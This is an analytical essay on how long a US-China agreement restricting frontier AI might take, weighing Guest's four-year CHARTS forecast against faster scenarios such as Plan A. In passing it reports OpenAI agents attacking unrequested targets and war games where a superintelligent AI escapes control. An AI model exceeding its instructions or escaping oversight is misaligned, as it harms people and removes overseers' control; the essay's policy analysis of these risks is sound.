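# How long an international agreement to restrict advanced AI would take, and which states it would need

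## What an agreement would restrict and how its timeline is measured

An international agreement to restrict advanced AI would commit states to restrict the development of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, often called frontier systems, and of the more capable ones that companies expect to build next. No such agreement exists. By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents, but neither had accepted a limit on what it may build. Several researchers have tried to forecast how long governments would need to negotiate such a limit once they took the danger seriously. Their forecasts range from under two years to about eight, and other observers expect no binding limit in time to matter. These views differ partly because people disagree about politics and partly because they are timing different things.

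### Why limits, and why between states

These proposals respond to the worry that AI could become capable of catastrophic damage before anyone knows how to control it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists economic upheaval, cyberattacks, new biological weapons and police-state surveillance among the dangers. It ranks the loss of control to "misaligned" systems, which pursue goals their developers never intended, above all of these. The paper comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who want a halt that could last decades. Many people who would not go that far still see a serious risk. In a 2023 survey cited in the paper, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at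 every task.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI progress, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Arms Control Association called the request vague in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

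In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further and argued for slowing capability gains now (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two spent studying today's models could greatly reduce the risk. Some governments were using similar language by then. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed world leaders' calls at the United Nations for pacing and coordination, but added that the situation needed practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*).

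A company or country could slow down alone, but each fears that a rival would overtake it. Suppose two states can each continue or stop. Continuing looks better whatever the rival does, because a state that continues keeps up if its rival continues and pulls ahead if its rival stops. So both continue, even if both would prefer that both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the AI companies. Scher and colleagues guess that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

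An agreement can ease the dilemma if each side can check that the other is complying, which is why so much of these proposals is about verification. The payoffs also depend on what governments believe. A state that expects the technology to escape everyone's control sees little gain in building it first, so it would rather stop if its rival also stops. It still has to decide whether to trust the rival. This is one reason to measure the timeline from when governments' beliefs change.

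Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the United States might not need other countries' cooperation if strict export controls on chips and very strong security around its trained models preserved its lead. It could then regulate frontier development at home for as long as its lead lasted, but a lead of about six months would leave little time for that.

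### What an agreement could limit

Many proposals begin by restricting training runs, the computations that produce a model. Researchers measure a run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations it takes. The most capable models tend to come from the largest runs, so MIRI's *Summary* (2026) treats computing power, or compute, as a useful but imperfect proxy for capability. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed banning all development above an agreed amount of compute. The MIRI draft agreement forbids runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. For scale, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, already public when the draft appeared, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

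A cap on the size of training runs becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research, namely work that advances towards superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) and work that would make the agreement harder to verify. Research is much harder to observe than a building full of chips, so their proposals include interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart add that limits may eventually have to cover the later stages of training and the running of finished models, as well as the first large run.

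Chips are easier to regulate because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones, and their supply chain is highly concentrated. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, many of which never train AI. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes letting a state import advanced chips only if an international body has certified its regulation of frontier AI, which would make access to chips a reward for joining.

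A milder restriction is Amodei's "pacing", under which companies would continue training but take enough time to make their models safe. Outside evaluators with employee-like access would confirm that they had done so. The plan's last step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, but only "to the extent this is possible". States would probably accept such a rule more readily than a ban, though they might argue longer about what counts as a violation.

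### CHARTS, a worked design

A forecast needs a reasonably definite agreement to be about. In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, sketched one called Collaborative Handling of Artificial intelligence Risks with Training Standards, or CHARTS. It has three main features:

- Governments and companies may not carry out training runs that have a high likelihood of producing powerful misaligned systems. Regulators would judge this from proxies such as the size of the run, or the use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success.
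- Members accept intrusive verification, through mechanisms on the chips themselves, on-site inspections and dedicated institutions.
- Members cooperate to keep AI chips, and possibly the equipment for making them, away from states outside the agreement.

Each feature depends on the others. Without inspections, the ban would depend on rivals trusting each other, and without export limits, a developer could move a banned training run to a country that had not joined. Guest assumed that both the United States and China would take part, since dangerous runs seemed disproportionately likely there and hostility between the two countries makes racing worse. The project was mostly about how feasible CHARTS was, rather than whether it would do good.

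CHARTS would require a state to let foreign inspectors near some of its most sensitive computing facilities and to give up training runs that might have benefited it. A hotline between two governments demands much less, so the time they take to set one up is weak evidence of how long they would take to agree to CHARTS.

### Treaties, executive agreements and joint statements

An international agreement can be a treaty, an executive agreement or a joint statement. A treaty binds its parties under international law, and an American president can ratify one only with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement can also bind the United States internationally, but the president makes it without that vote, so it is quicker to adopt and often easier for a successor to abandon. A joint statement records what governments believe or intend and normally creates no legal duty.

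The US-Chinese announcements of September 2026 were political statements, and the two governments issued different texts. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with its next exchange to take place "by November 2026". China's State Council called it an AI dialogue and put the exchange "in November 2026". The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the American name does not imply a focus on superhuman systems. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) is also a political statement, in which several governments reaffirm a "shared interest and common responsibility" in building safe AI.

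An agreement in principle is a political commitment to a goal or a first step, with the binding terms left for later. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping made one in November 2026 when they agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. Their agreement places no limit on developing more capable systems.

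Guest thought a treaty suited CHARTS best because of how much the agreement would restrict and inspect. But Guest also estimated at least a 40% chance that CHARTS, if it came about, would begin as something less formal. The form affects the timeline because leaders can act on a political commitment the day they announce it, whereas a treaty usually still has to be ratified.

### The stages of the timeline

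The path from alarm to a working agreement has seven stages, and each has a date that people can argue about.

| Stage | What happens | Why the date can be unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger event | An incident, discovery or publication leads governments to seek an agreement | Several events may add up, with none decisive |
| Risk awareness moment | Concern in a given group is high enough to make extreme measures possible | Nobody can observe it directly |
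| Start of formal talks | Delegations begin to negotiate | Informal or secret talks may come first |
| Agreement in principle | Leaders commit to a goal or a first step | The commitment may be vague |
| Signature | Governments sign a finished text | Some states may sign years after others |
| Entry into force | The text becomes legally binding, often after a set number of ratifications | States may follow the terms earlier, or never ratify |
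| Working verification | Each party can check on the others | An inspection body may exist long before its first inspection |

The gaps between the later stages can be long. States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but it did not enter into force until April 1997. The stages can also come out of order. Governments opened the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for signature in 1996 and set up a preparatory commission for it that year, but the treaty was still not in force 25 years later.

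*Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* (Guest, 2023) defines a risk awareness moment, Guest's own term, as the point after which the relevant audience is so concerned about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures become "possible, though not inevitable". Extreme measures are those that were previously almost unthinkable in politics or that are very burdensome, such as monitoring the exact use of every major computing cluster. The relevant audience depends on the measure. For example, a pact between AI companies might need only their leaders to be worried. For CHARTS, Guest thought it about 90% likely that policy elites in at least one of the two powers would have to reach such a moment, and about 60% likely that the general public in at least one of them would have to.

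People often talk instead of a "warning shot", an alarming event that falls short of catastrophe. Guest's term, "risk awareness moment", describes a state of opinion, whatever produced it. The cause could be an AI weapon that killed civilians against its commander's intent, a popular film, or a steady run of frightening research results. Opinion might shift overnight or over years. In Guest's examples from other fields, the attacks of 11 September 2001 immediately made extreme counter-terrorism measures politically possible, while concern about climate change built up gradually. A smaller difference is that a warning shot can fail to change anyone's mind, whereas a risk awareness moment has by definition changed what is politically possible.

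Even then, an agreement may not follow. Guest gives three reasons: officials may be unable to put adequate measures in place in time, they may decide the benefits of AI justify the danger, or they may fail to reach a deal because each side expects the other to cheat.

This makes the concept useful for reasoning about politics but hard to use for measuring a timeline. Often nobody can tell whether an extreme measure has become possible until someone attempts it. If no agreement appears, observers can disagree about whether the moment never came or whether it came and the bargaining failed. A trigger event is usually easier to date, but elite opinion might change a week after it or not at all.

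Forecasters who expect the same events can give very different timelines if they measure to different stages. Suppose that an AI system disables a national power grid in January 2030, and that two forecasters, Ana and Ben, both expect the following events. Policy elites reach a risk awareness moment in July 2030, and formal talks open in January 2031. Leaders announce an agreement in principle in July 2031. Their governments sign a treaty in January 2034, it enters into force that July, and inspectors are at work by January 2035. Ana, who counts from the incident to the leaders' announcement, says an agreement will take eighteen months, while Ben, who counts from the incident until inspectors are at work, says five years.

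The same treaty would take three years if measured from the opening of talks to signature. Guest's forecast of about four years runs from the risk awareness moment to signature, which takes three and a half years on Ana and Ben's calendar.

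## The case for about four years

In 2023 Guest forecast that the United States and China would sign an agreement like CHARTS about four years after a risk awareness moment among policy elites and the general public, with a 90% interval of two to eight years. The forecast assumes that the two governments respond by negotiating seriously, which Guest thought less likely than not. Four years is therefore an estimate of how long a successful negotiation would take. Guest estimated the chance of success separately.

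The method is reference class forecasting, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock promotes. A forecaster first looks at how long similar things took (the "outside view") and then adjusts for whatever is different about the new case (the "inside view"). The outside view is a useful check here because it is as easy to imagine frightened leaders signing an agreement within weeks as it is to imagine them arguing for decades.

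### Five sets of past agreements

Guest chose five reference classes, found the mean time in each and gave each class a weight. Each class adds its mean multiplied by its weight to the weighted average.

| Reference class | Weight | Mean time (years) | Adds to average (years) | Period measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral nuclear arms control | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 | Start of formal talks to signature |
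| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 | Start of formal talks to signature |
| Safeguards agreements of richer states | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to entry into force of the safeguards agreement |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 | First written proposal to signature |
| Security agreements among those that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 | First written proposal to signature |
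| Weighted average | 100% | | 4.54 | |

The bilateral class covers the strategic arms agreements between Washington and Moscow, such as SALT I and New START. The "first agreements" class has only three members: SALT I, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Each was the first of its kind, as an AI agreement would be. The NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to conclude safeguards agreements, which let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear activities. Guest left out poorer states because they were less able to build a bomb.

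The two multilateral classes, which together carry half of the total weight, both use data compiled by the political scientist Nicole Simonelli. *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (Gilligan and Simonelli) introduces a database of 170 agreements across several issue areas, recording how long each negotiation lasted, who made the first proposal and how many states took part. *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli 2011) analyses 168 negotiations and finds that when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, security talks lasted longer and talks on other subjects were shorter. This gives Guest some reason to treat security agreements proposed by great powers as a separate class, although the mean for that class is only a few months above the mean for all multilateral agreements.

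Guest's choice of weights matters very little. If every class had a weight of 20%, the average would be 4.56 years. Whether to include the safeguards agreements matters much more, since they supply about two-fifths of the total. Without them, the other four classes contribute 2.66 years on 80% of the weight, which gives an average of about 3.3 years. No reweighting of those four could raise the average above 3.9 years.

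There is a good case for leaving the safeguards agreements out. A state negotiating one had already joined the NPT, so it was only working out how to apply a bargain it had accepted. The measured period also starts when the state joined, which may be well before talks began, and ends at entry into force, whereas Guest's forecast ends at signature. On the other hand, this class is the most directly about admitting foreign inspectors, which members of CHARTS would have to do. Richer states took more than nine years on average even after accepting the principle, which is somewhat ominous. Giving the class a smaller weight therefore seems more reasonable than leaving it out. At 10%, with the other weights scaled up to match, the average is 3.9 years.

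The column of means in Guest's table originally showed, by mistake, the longest time in each class. Guest has since corrected it. The corrected figures reproduce the average of 4.5 years, so the mistake does not seem to have affected the forecast.

### From 4.5 years to four

The largest adjustment is for fear. Leaders who think AI might soon cause a catastrophe should be in more of a hurry than the leaders who made most of the agreements in the table. Guest expected this to shorten the talks, but did not cut the estimate further because even frightened leaders may negotiate slowly while researchers find out which measures would reduce the risk. Signing early could commit them to the wrong ones. For example, they might limit the size of training runs and learn a year later that the danger lay in another part of the process.

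Guest shortened the estimate with a medium-sized adjustment for better technology, since language models might help negotiators find compromises, and a small one for preparatory work by people who were already worried about AI. Guest then lengthened it with two small adjustments, because AI is somewhat harder to verify than many of the weapons in the reference classes and because states seem to have made fewer international agreements since the Cold War. Guest also allowed for the gap between the risk awareness moment and the start of talks, which the historical figures leave out, but expected urgency to keep that gap to months.

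These considerations take only about half a year off the historical average. If the gap before talks is four months, for example, Guest's estimate leaves about three years and eight months for the talks themselves, some ten months less than the average. That is a modest reduction for fear of catastrophe, and anyone who expects fear to overwhelm the usual obstacles will arrive at a much lower estimate. Dropping the safeguards class also gives a much lower estimate, because the average is then 3.3 years, and reducing it by the same proportion as the half-year cut gives just under three.

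There are also reasons to think the discount is too large. For *Evolution of Treaties*, written for the Secure World Foundation, Bennett (2025) studied ten arms control treaties and interviewed 21 diplomats and other experts. He found that most such treaties begin in "acute urgency", after a disaster or under the threat of one. If so, the nuclear classes already reflect some of the urgency that Guest adjusts for, and counting it again would make the forecast too short. This objection is weaker for the broad multilateral class, which covers many subjects that caused no alarm. The degree of urgency also matters, because negotiators who believe they have two years before a catastrophe may behave quite differently from those who have lived with nuclear weapons for two decades.

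Guest's allowance for verification looks small given what Bennett heard. Bennett heard that states are far more likely to agree on a text if it has no verification regime, and that they have more trouble with dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. CHARTS would need extensive verification of a dual-use technology. Guest answers that CHARTS regulates computing hardware, and that it is easier to define what is allowed for hardware than for software. This is a fair point about definitions, but states would still have to accept inspections.

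The adjustment for technology may also deserve little weight. Much of the delay Bennett describes comes from elections, changes of personnel and disagreements between ministries within a single government. Language models might well produce better compromise texts, but these would not remove a defence ministry's objection to inspectors.

The decline of agreements since the Cold War has also continued. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, expired in February 2026. Russia had suspended it three years earlier, leaving it a "hollow shell" (Albertson 2026). This is probably stronger evidence about whether great powers will open talks than about how long the talks would take once leaders wanted an agreement, so it is a better reason to lower Guest's 40% than to raise the four-year estimate.

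Guest's 90% interval of two to eight years can be read in two ways. Guest's 90% intervals generally give the range in which Guest expected the estimate to end up after further research. For this forecast, though, Guest also describes imagining a roughly lognormal distribution, which suggests a range for the negotiating time itself. In a lognormal distribution, the time is as likely to be less than half the middle estimate as more than twice it, so two and eight years exactly fit a middle estimate of four. If the interval does describe the negotiating time, there is a 5% chance of signature within two years and only about a 1% chance within eighteen months.

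The range may be too narrow. In the weighted historical data, 90% of the points lie between 2.1 and 9.4 years. Guest warned that this spread was too small, because the calculation treats the classes as independent when some agreements appear in more than one. SALT I is in both nuclear classes, and the last class in the table is a subset of the one above it. Guest tried to correct for this by judgement, yet the final interval is slightly narrower than the historical one, even in proportion to its length. This may be justified because the classes mix urgent talks with leisurely ones, whereas the forecast is only about urgent ones. But nobody has observed governments negotiating under this kind of fear, which seems to call for a wider range.

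### The 40% chance of serious negotiations

Guest thought it about 40% likely that the United States and China would negotiate seriously for CHARTS, given two conditions. The first is that policy elites and the general public in both countries have had a risk awareness moment. The second is that longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's long-term future, and the overlapping effective altruism movement push hard for the agreement, with at least ten full-time staff working mainly to bring it about, from a field of about 100 people in 2023. The field would also have to accept a loss of credibility like the one that followed the "Slaughterbots" campaign against autonomous weapons, which some people in the US government considered sensationalist.

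The 40% is the product of two estimates. One is Guest's 60% chance that the United States and some of its allies would agree informally on what they wanted from China. The main reason for optimism is that, by assumption, most people already accept that the danger is great, and CHARTS would be a good way to reduce it. But the allies might not trust China to comply, some influential groups might oppose any major agreement with Beijing on principle, and the governments might not want to give up useful training runs or their freedom of action.

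If the allies did agree, Guest gave a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow. By then the United States would have accepted the idea of a deal, which would remove a large obstacle. The talks could still fail, most obviously if one side refused adequate verification. Multiplying 60% by 70% gives 42%, which Guest rounded to 40%.

Guest called talks "serious" only if every party acts in good faith and wants an agreement strongly enough that they would eventually reach one, unless an existential catastrophe or a point of no return came first. A point of no return is the point after which an agreement could no longer meaningfully reduce the risk. Talks that collapse over inspections don't count as serious under this definition, so they belong to the other 60% of cases.

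Quoting "about four years" without the 40% makes Guest's forecast sound far more optimistic than it is. The next table combines the two figures, treating the interval as a lognormal distribution of negotiating times. It assumes that both conditions hold and that no catastrophe or point of no return comes first.

| Years after the risk awareness moment | Chance of a signed agreement if talks are serious | Chance of a signed agreement overall |
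|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 2% |
| 3 | 25% | 10% |
| 4 | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 83% | 33% |
| 8 | 95% | 38% |

So even if both publics and both elites are alarmed and a dedicated campaign is under way, the chance of a signed agreement within four years is only about one in five by Guest's numbers. The right-hand column depends heavily on the 60% and the 70%, for which Guest had no historical data. Guest looked hard for figures on how often proposed agreements come about, found none, and was more than 90% confident that nobody had published a good dataset on this.

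Some relevant data exist, at least for narrower sets of agreements. Kreps's dataset in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* covers all arms control agreements proposed since 1945 and gives signature dates for those that states signed. The share of proposals that were signed would be a natural starting point for an estimate like Guest's, though many of the proposals presumably came from governments under much less pressure than Guest imagines.

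Military alliances offer another comparison. Poast (2012) assembled original data on European alliance negotiations that failed between 1860 and 1945 in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*. His later book, *Arguing About Alliances*, extends the period back to 1815. Its sample covers talks about fighting together, with at least one European state and no more than five participants. Half of the negotiations in the sample failed, according to *Roundtable XII-7* (Fuhrmann, Kim and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of the book.

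A success rate of one half does not transfer directly to AI. States negotiating an alliance want to add to each other's strength, while parties to CHARTS would be limiting their own. Scott Wolford, one of the reviewers, also points out that states choose whom to negotiate with, so they rule out many unsuitable partners before talks begin. The United States and China could not rule each other out, because CHARTS needs both of them. One might therefore expect them to succeed less often than Poast's negotiators, although a shared fear of catastrophe could make up for this.

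### What the missing failures do to the estimate

All five reference classes contain only agreements that states concluded, but someone opening talks cannot know whether they will produce one. Guest uses the classes only to estimate how long successful talks take, which is where the four years comes from, and the 40% covers the chance that talks succeed. This answers the simplest version of the objection, but I think a subtler version still holds.

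Suppose ten pairs of governments open talks. Five pairs sign after three years. The other five would have needed ten years, but in the fourth year new leaders come to power and abandon the talks. A dataset of signed agreements contains only the first five pairs and gives a mean of three years. Guest's definition of serious talks, however, covers parties who would keep going until they agreed. If all ten pairs had kept going, the mean would have been six and a half years.

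Completed agreements seem to make negotiation look quicker than it is, because slow talks are more likely to fail and drop out of the record. Bennett found that shorter negotiations are generally more likely to succeed, chiefly because they leave less time for governments, security conditions and the negotiators themselves to change. This explanation is plausible, although his evidence has a selection problem too. He chose his ten treaties partly for their ratifications, compliance and reduction of harm, and his interviewees were mostly Western.

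In Guest's defence, parties who were that determined would probably also negotiate faster, so the five slow pairs might not have needed ten years. Without data on how long failed talks lasted, we can't tell how far the two effects cancel out. Leaving out the failures makes Guest's average too low, while including the safeguards class probably makes it too high. Four years could be about right because these two errors offset each other, but that is weaker support than well-matched cases would give.

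### When the clock starts

Guest describes the 4.5-year average as the time from the start of formal negotiations to signature, but only the two nuclear arms control classes, which carry 30% of the weight, measure exactly that. The multilateral classes start from the first written proposal, which may come well before formal talks. Guest also acknowledges that the data leave out progress that states made before the official start.

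That earlier period can be very long. According to Bennett, most arms control treaties take decades to make, and states often work out definitions and methods of verification long before they can use them. Some states worked on verification for the Chemical Weapons Convention for 30 years beforehand, and negotiators could draw on that work once an agreement was politically possible. Counting from the start of formal talks therefore makes the process look much faster than it was.

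This is not necessarily a mistake for Guest's purposes, because the forecast starts at a risk awareness moment, and people can prepare before one arrives. Researchers have already proposed ways to verify an AI agreement and drafted a treaty text, so governments would have something to build on. Still, a few years of work, mostly outside government, is little compared with three decades. If the historical talks were quick because the technical problems had largely been solved beforehand, AI negotiators may have to solve theirs during the talks. Guest's small adjustment for preparation shortens the estimate, but a comparison with these treaties might well lengthen it.

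The risk awareness moment is also hard to date precisely, because the forecast assumes one among elites and the public in both countries. Guest thought a moment in only one country might be enough for an agreement, since the worried government could offer the other concessions on unrelated issues. The forecast assumes both because Guest expected them to come close together, and was 70% confident that Chinese policy elites would follow American ones within a year. Someone who counts from when Washington becomes alarmed might therefore have to add several months, or more if Beijing is slow to follow.

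### Later use of the estimate

Guest has corrected the table but otherwise left the published forecast unchanged. Guest had hoped to estimate later how much time would separate a risk awareness moment from a point of no return, and how dangerous the negotiating period would be. The forecast includes neither estimate, so it cannot show whether four years would be soon enough.

A report written under the Bristol AI Safety Centre later in 2023 used Guest's four years as its working figure, open to revision. Its author had initially expected an agreement within one to two years of a risk awareness moment, especially if governments agreed in principle first and sorted out the details later, but deferred to Guest because Guest had done more research on the question. The report is therefore not independent evidence for four years.

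## The case for two years or less

The Bristol report's first estimate was one to two years. This was an intuition about how quickly frightened officials would act, not based on a set of past cases, and the report's author abandoned it in favour of Guest's estimate of four years. The one-to-two-year estimate starts from a risk awareness moment among policy elites in the United States and China, which the author thought might already be under way in 2023, and it leaves out public opinion.

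If Guest's interval describes the negotiating time, it implies a 5% chance of a signature within two years and roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance within one. Anyone who expects an agreement in one to two years must think that fear speeds up bargaining far more than Guest allowed, or have in mind a simpler agreement than CHARTS. People who have since argued that an agreement could come quickly rely partly on each of these assumptions.

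### What a frightened government would want

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, answers its title question with "Not if they understand the threat." Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, including its builders, so a government that agreed would gain nothing by cheating and would want to help enforce the ban. They point out that North Korea broke international law to build nuclear weapons but has never used them on its enemies, because its leaders know that nobody wins a nuclear war. They think people who expect some country to defect are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone.

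A rough calculation shows how much a leader's choice depends on those percentages. Suppose a leader thinks extinction would be ten times as bad as winning the race would be good, and values a halt by both sides at zero. If the rival has already halted, racing at a 5% risk of extinction is worth 0.95 − (10 × 0.05) = 0.45, so the leader races. At a 20% risk, racing is worth 0.8 − (10 × 0.2) = −1.2, so the leader halts too. The leader switches from racing to halting at a risk of about 9%. With these values, leaders could think extinction far less likely than Yudkowsky and Soares do and still prefer a halt.

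But if the rival is still racing, a leader who halts still faces most of the danger and gives up the chance of coming first. So each side would halt if it expected the other to halt, and otherwise race. Katzke (2025) analyses the race to superintelligence as a "trust dilemma" of this kind and concludes that cooperation is achievable. It should be easier than in the prisoner's dilemma, where each side wants to exploit the other's restraint. Negotiators would mainly have to convince each government that the other had really stopped.

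The two governments need not be equally afraid. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) describes a plausible world in which one is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other "has enough doubt to give it pause". Yudkowsky and Soares also would not wait for every other country to join, so the coalition could begin sooner. They think that if the major powers made clear they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own survival, even a sceptical leader would probably not try it. They accept that signatories might have to use military force against a country that did.

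This argument concerns what governments would want once they were frightened enough. It doesn't show how many months an agreement would take, and it is weakest for governments near the 9% threshold, where a slightly more optimistic briefing from an AI company could change what they want.

### Rivals with a common enemy

The historical evidence for a fast agreement comes mostly from war. MIRI lists seven coalitions of rivals or enemies. Greek cities suspended their own wars to fight Persia, China's Nationalists and Communists interrupted a civil war to fight Japan, and the United States and Iran fought on the same side against ISIS in Iraq. MIRI thinks these cases are a better model for an AI agreement than nuclear non-proliferation, because a coalition forms to defeat an urgent threat, often at great sacrifice, and its members can become rivals again afterwards.

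Of these cases, the Second World War best supports a short timeline. Winston Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, offered the Soviet Union help as soon as Germany invaded it in June 1941, and the two countries signed a short mutual assistance agreement within three weeks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses the same example in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). He expects cooperation on AI to resemble the wartime alliance more than a treaty conference, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact about who should do what next. This kind of cooperation can begin long before a treaty is ready to sign.

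But the three weeks are counted from the invasion in June 1941, and Germany had looked dangerous for years before that. In 1939 the Soviet Union responded to the danger by making a pact with Hitler. In China, Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, but MIRI dates the united front from 1936. Rivals in these cases joined forces quickly once each of them felt directly under attack, and often slowly or not at all while the threat was still growing. States might therefore agree quickly if a risk awareness moment arrived overnight, but slowly or not at all if it built up over several years of worrying research results.

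The allies also promised each other something quite different from what CHARTS would require. They agreed to use their weapons against a third party, but not to stop developing weapons or to let each other's inspectors into their laboratories. The United States tried to hide its atomic bomb project from the Soviet Union, while Soviet spies infiltrated it. Kokotajlo fairly cites the spying to show that allies can cooperate without much trust, but the alliance did not extend to the bomb, which was the closest thing in that war to advanced AI.

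MIRI concedes that the threat from AI could be seen as unclear, not external, or impossible to defeat. It replies that the threat should become clearer with time, and that people could come to see a data centre full of superhuman systems as something like a hostile foreign country. They might, but until very late those systems would be profitable products of the coalition's own companies, whereas people in London in 1941 had no financial stake in the German army.

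### Starting without the details

Supporters of a treaty also argue that governments can start negotiating before they know what the rules would be. When states give something up in a treaty, they normally start from a shared goal and work out the terms in the talks. Countries that want a free trade agreement, for example, agree that they want more trade and then argue about which industries to protect. Each side learns during the talks what the other won't accept, so a confident claim that "China would never agree" is premature before anyone has asked China about a particular package.

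This is a good answer to people who want to postpone talks until researchers have settled every technical question, but a weaker reason to expect quick results. The nuclear powers did begin with a widely shared wish to avoid nuclear war, and they pursued it one piece at a time, with a partial test ban in 1963, the NPT in 1968 and SALT I in 1972. Members of the World Health Organization agreed in 2021, during COVID-19, that they needed a binding instrument on pandemics, but they wanted it to do very different things and didn't adopt one until May 2025.

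"Nobody builds superintelligence until it is safe" is a much narrower goal than better pandemic policy, so AI negotiators might have less to argue about. They could also start with a crude deal, such as one in which the two governments each destroy an agreed share of their AI chips once systems reach a certain level of capability. This would waste useful chips, but inspectors can confirm that a chip has been destroyed much more easily than they can confirm what a working one is computing. The deal would still require a reasonably good count of each side's chips.

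### Plan A

The most detailed account of a fast deal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 and usually known as Plan A. It is a recommendation rather than a prediction. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year." Without a deal, superintelligence arrives in 2030 in the scenario. With one, events go roughly as follows:

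1. AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028, and the candidates offer increasingly bold plans for dealing with it.
2. In 2029 the United States and China make a deal. Each declares its computing power, and together they take control of the supply of new chips. They trace about 98.5% of existing chips and move them to licensed data centres, which the other side's auditors can inspect.
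3. New training runs stop everywhere, while the two governments hold long talks on a joint regime for restarting them.
4. In the early 2030s training resumes at a controlled pace. Frontier companies must open up their research, and both countries raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same time and by the same amount.
5. In the mid-2030s development pauses again, at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Vast numbers of these systems then work on how to make more powerful ones safe.
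6. Around 2040, if that work has succeeded, development restarts and superintelligence follows.

In Kokotajlo's account, other countries with significant AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain join over "a year or two". Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this account assumes away another set of political conflicts.

The scenario allows very little time between crisis and deal. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* summarises it as an election "all about AI" in 2028, with one of the plans adopted in 2029. That sequence takes at most two years from the start of 2028, or less than half a year from election day if the deal comes in the new president's first months.

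These dates are weak evidence about how fast real governments would move. Kokotajlo said on Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws* that the scenario assumes the American government does what its authors recommend, and they put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat" while its rivals have to behave believably. Plan A therefore argues that China might accept a good offer quickly, but does not address how long Washington would take to make one. Guest's outside view covers both governments, including their elections and disputes between ministries.

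The 2029 deal is also a different milestone from Guest's. It restricts AI development by stopping training, but the lasting rules come out of the long talks that follow. If training resumes under those rules in 2032, for example, the full regime will have taken about four years from the 2028 crisis. On that reading, Plan A and Guest hardly disagree about CHARTS, though Plan A adds a halt near the beginning.

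### How suddenly governments can change course

Kokotajlo takes such a quick halt seriously mainly because governments have recently changed their minds faster than almost anyone expected. He points to the Trump administration, which opposed any AI regulation but then ordered a stop to the deployment of one of Anthropic's models for fear that users could get around its safeguards. Mowshowitz adds the example of the Covid pandemic, when governments closed most of public life and handed out trillions in cash, measures that would have sounded absurd in January 2020. These cases show that governments can adopt a "politically impossible" policy within weeks. But each government acted on its own territory, and none needed a rival's consent or had to check that the rival was doing the same.

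War games resemble the real problem more closely. Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 of them, and in a good number, though not most, the American and Chinese players agree to something as drastic as unplugging their data centres. They usually agree too late, after a superintelligent AI has escaped control. The games suggest that leaders who are frightened enough would accept extreme measures with little negotiation. They are probably much weaker evidence of how many months an agreement would take, because players can agree to a shutdown without first getting a defence ministry's approval.

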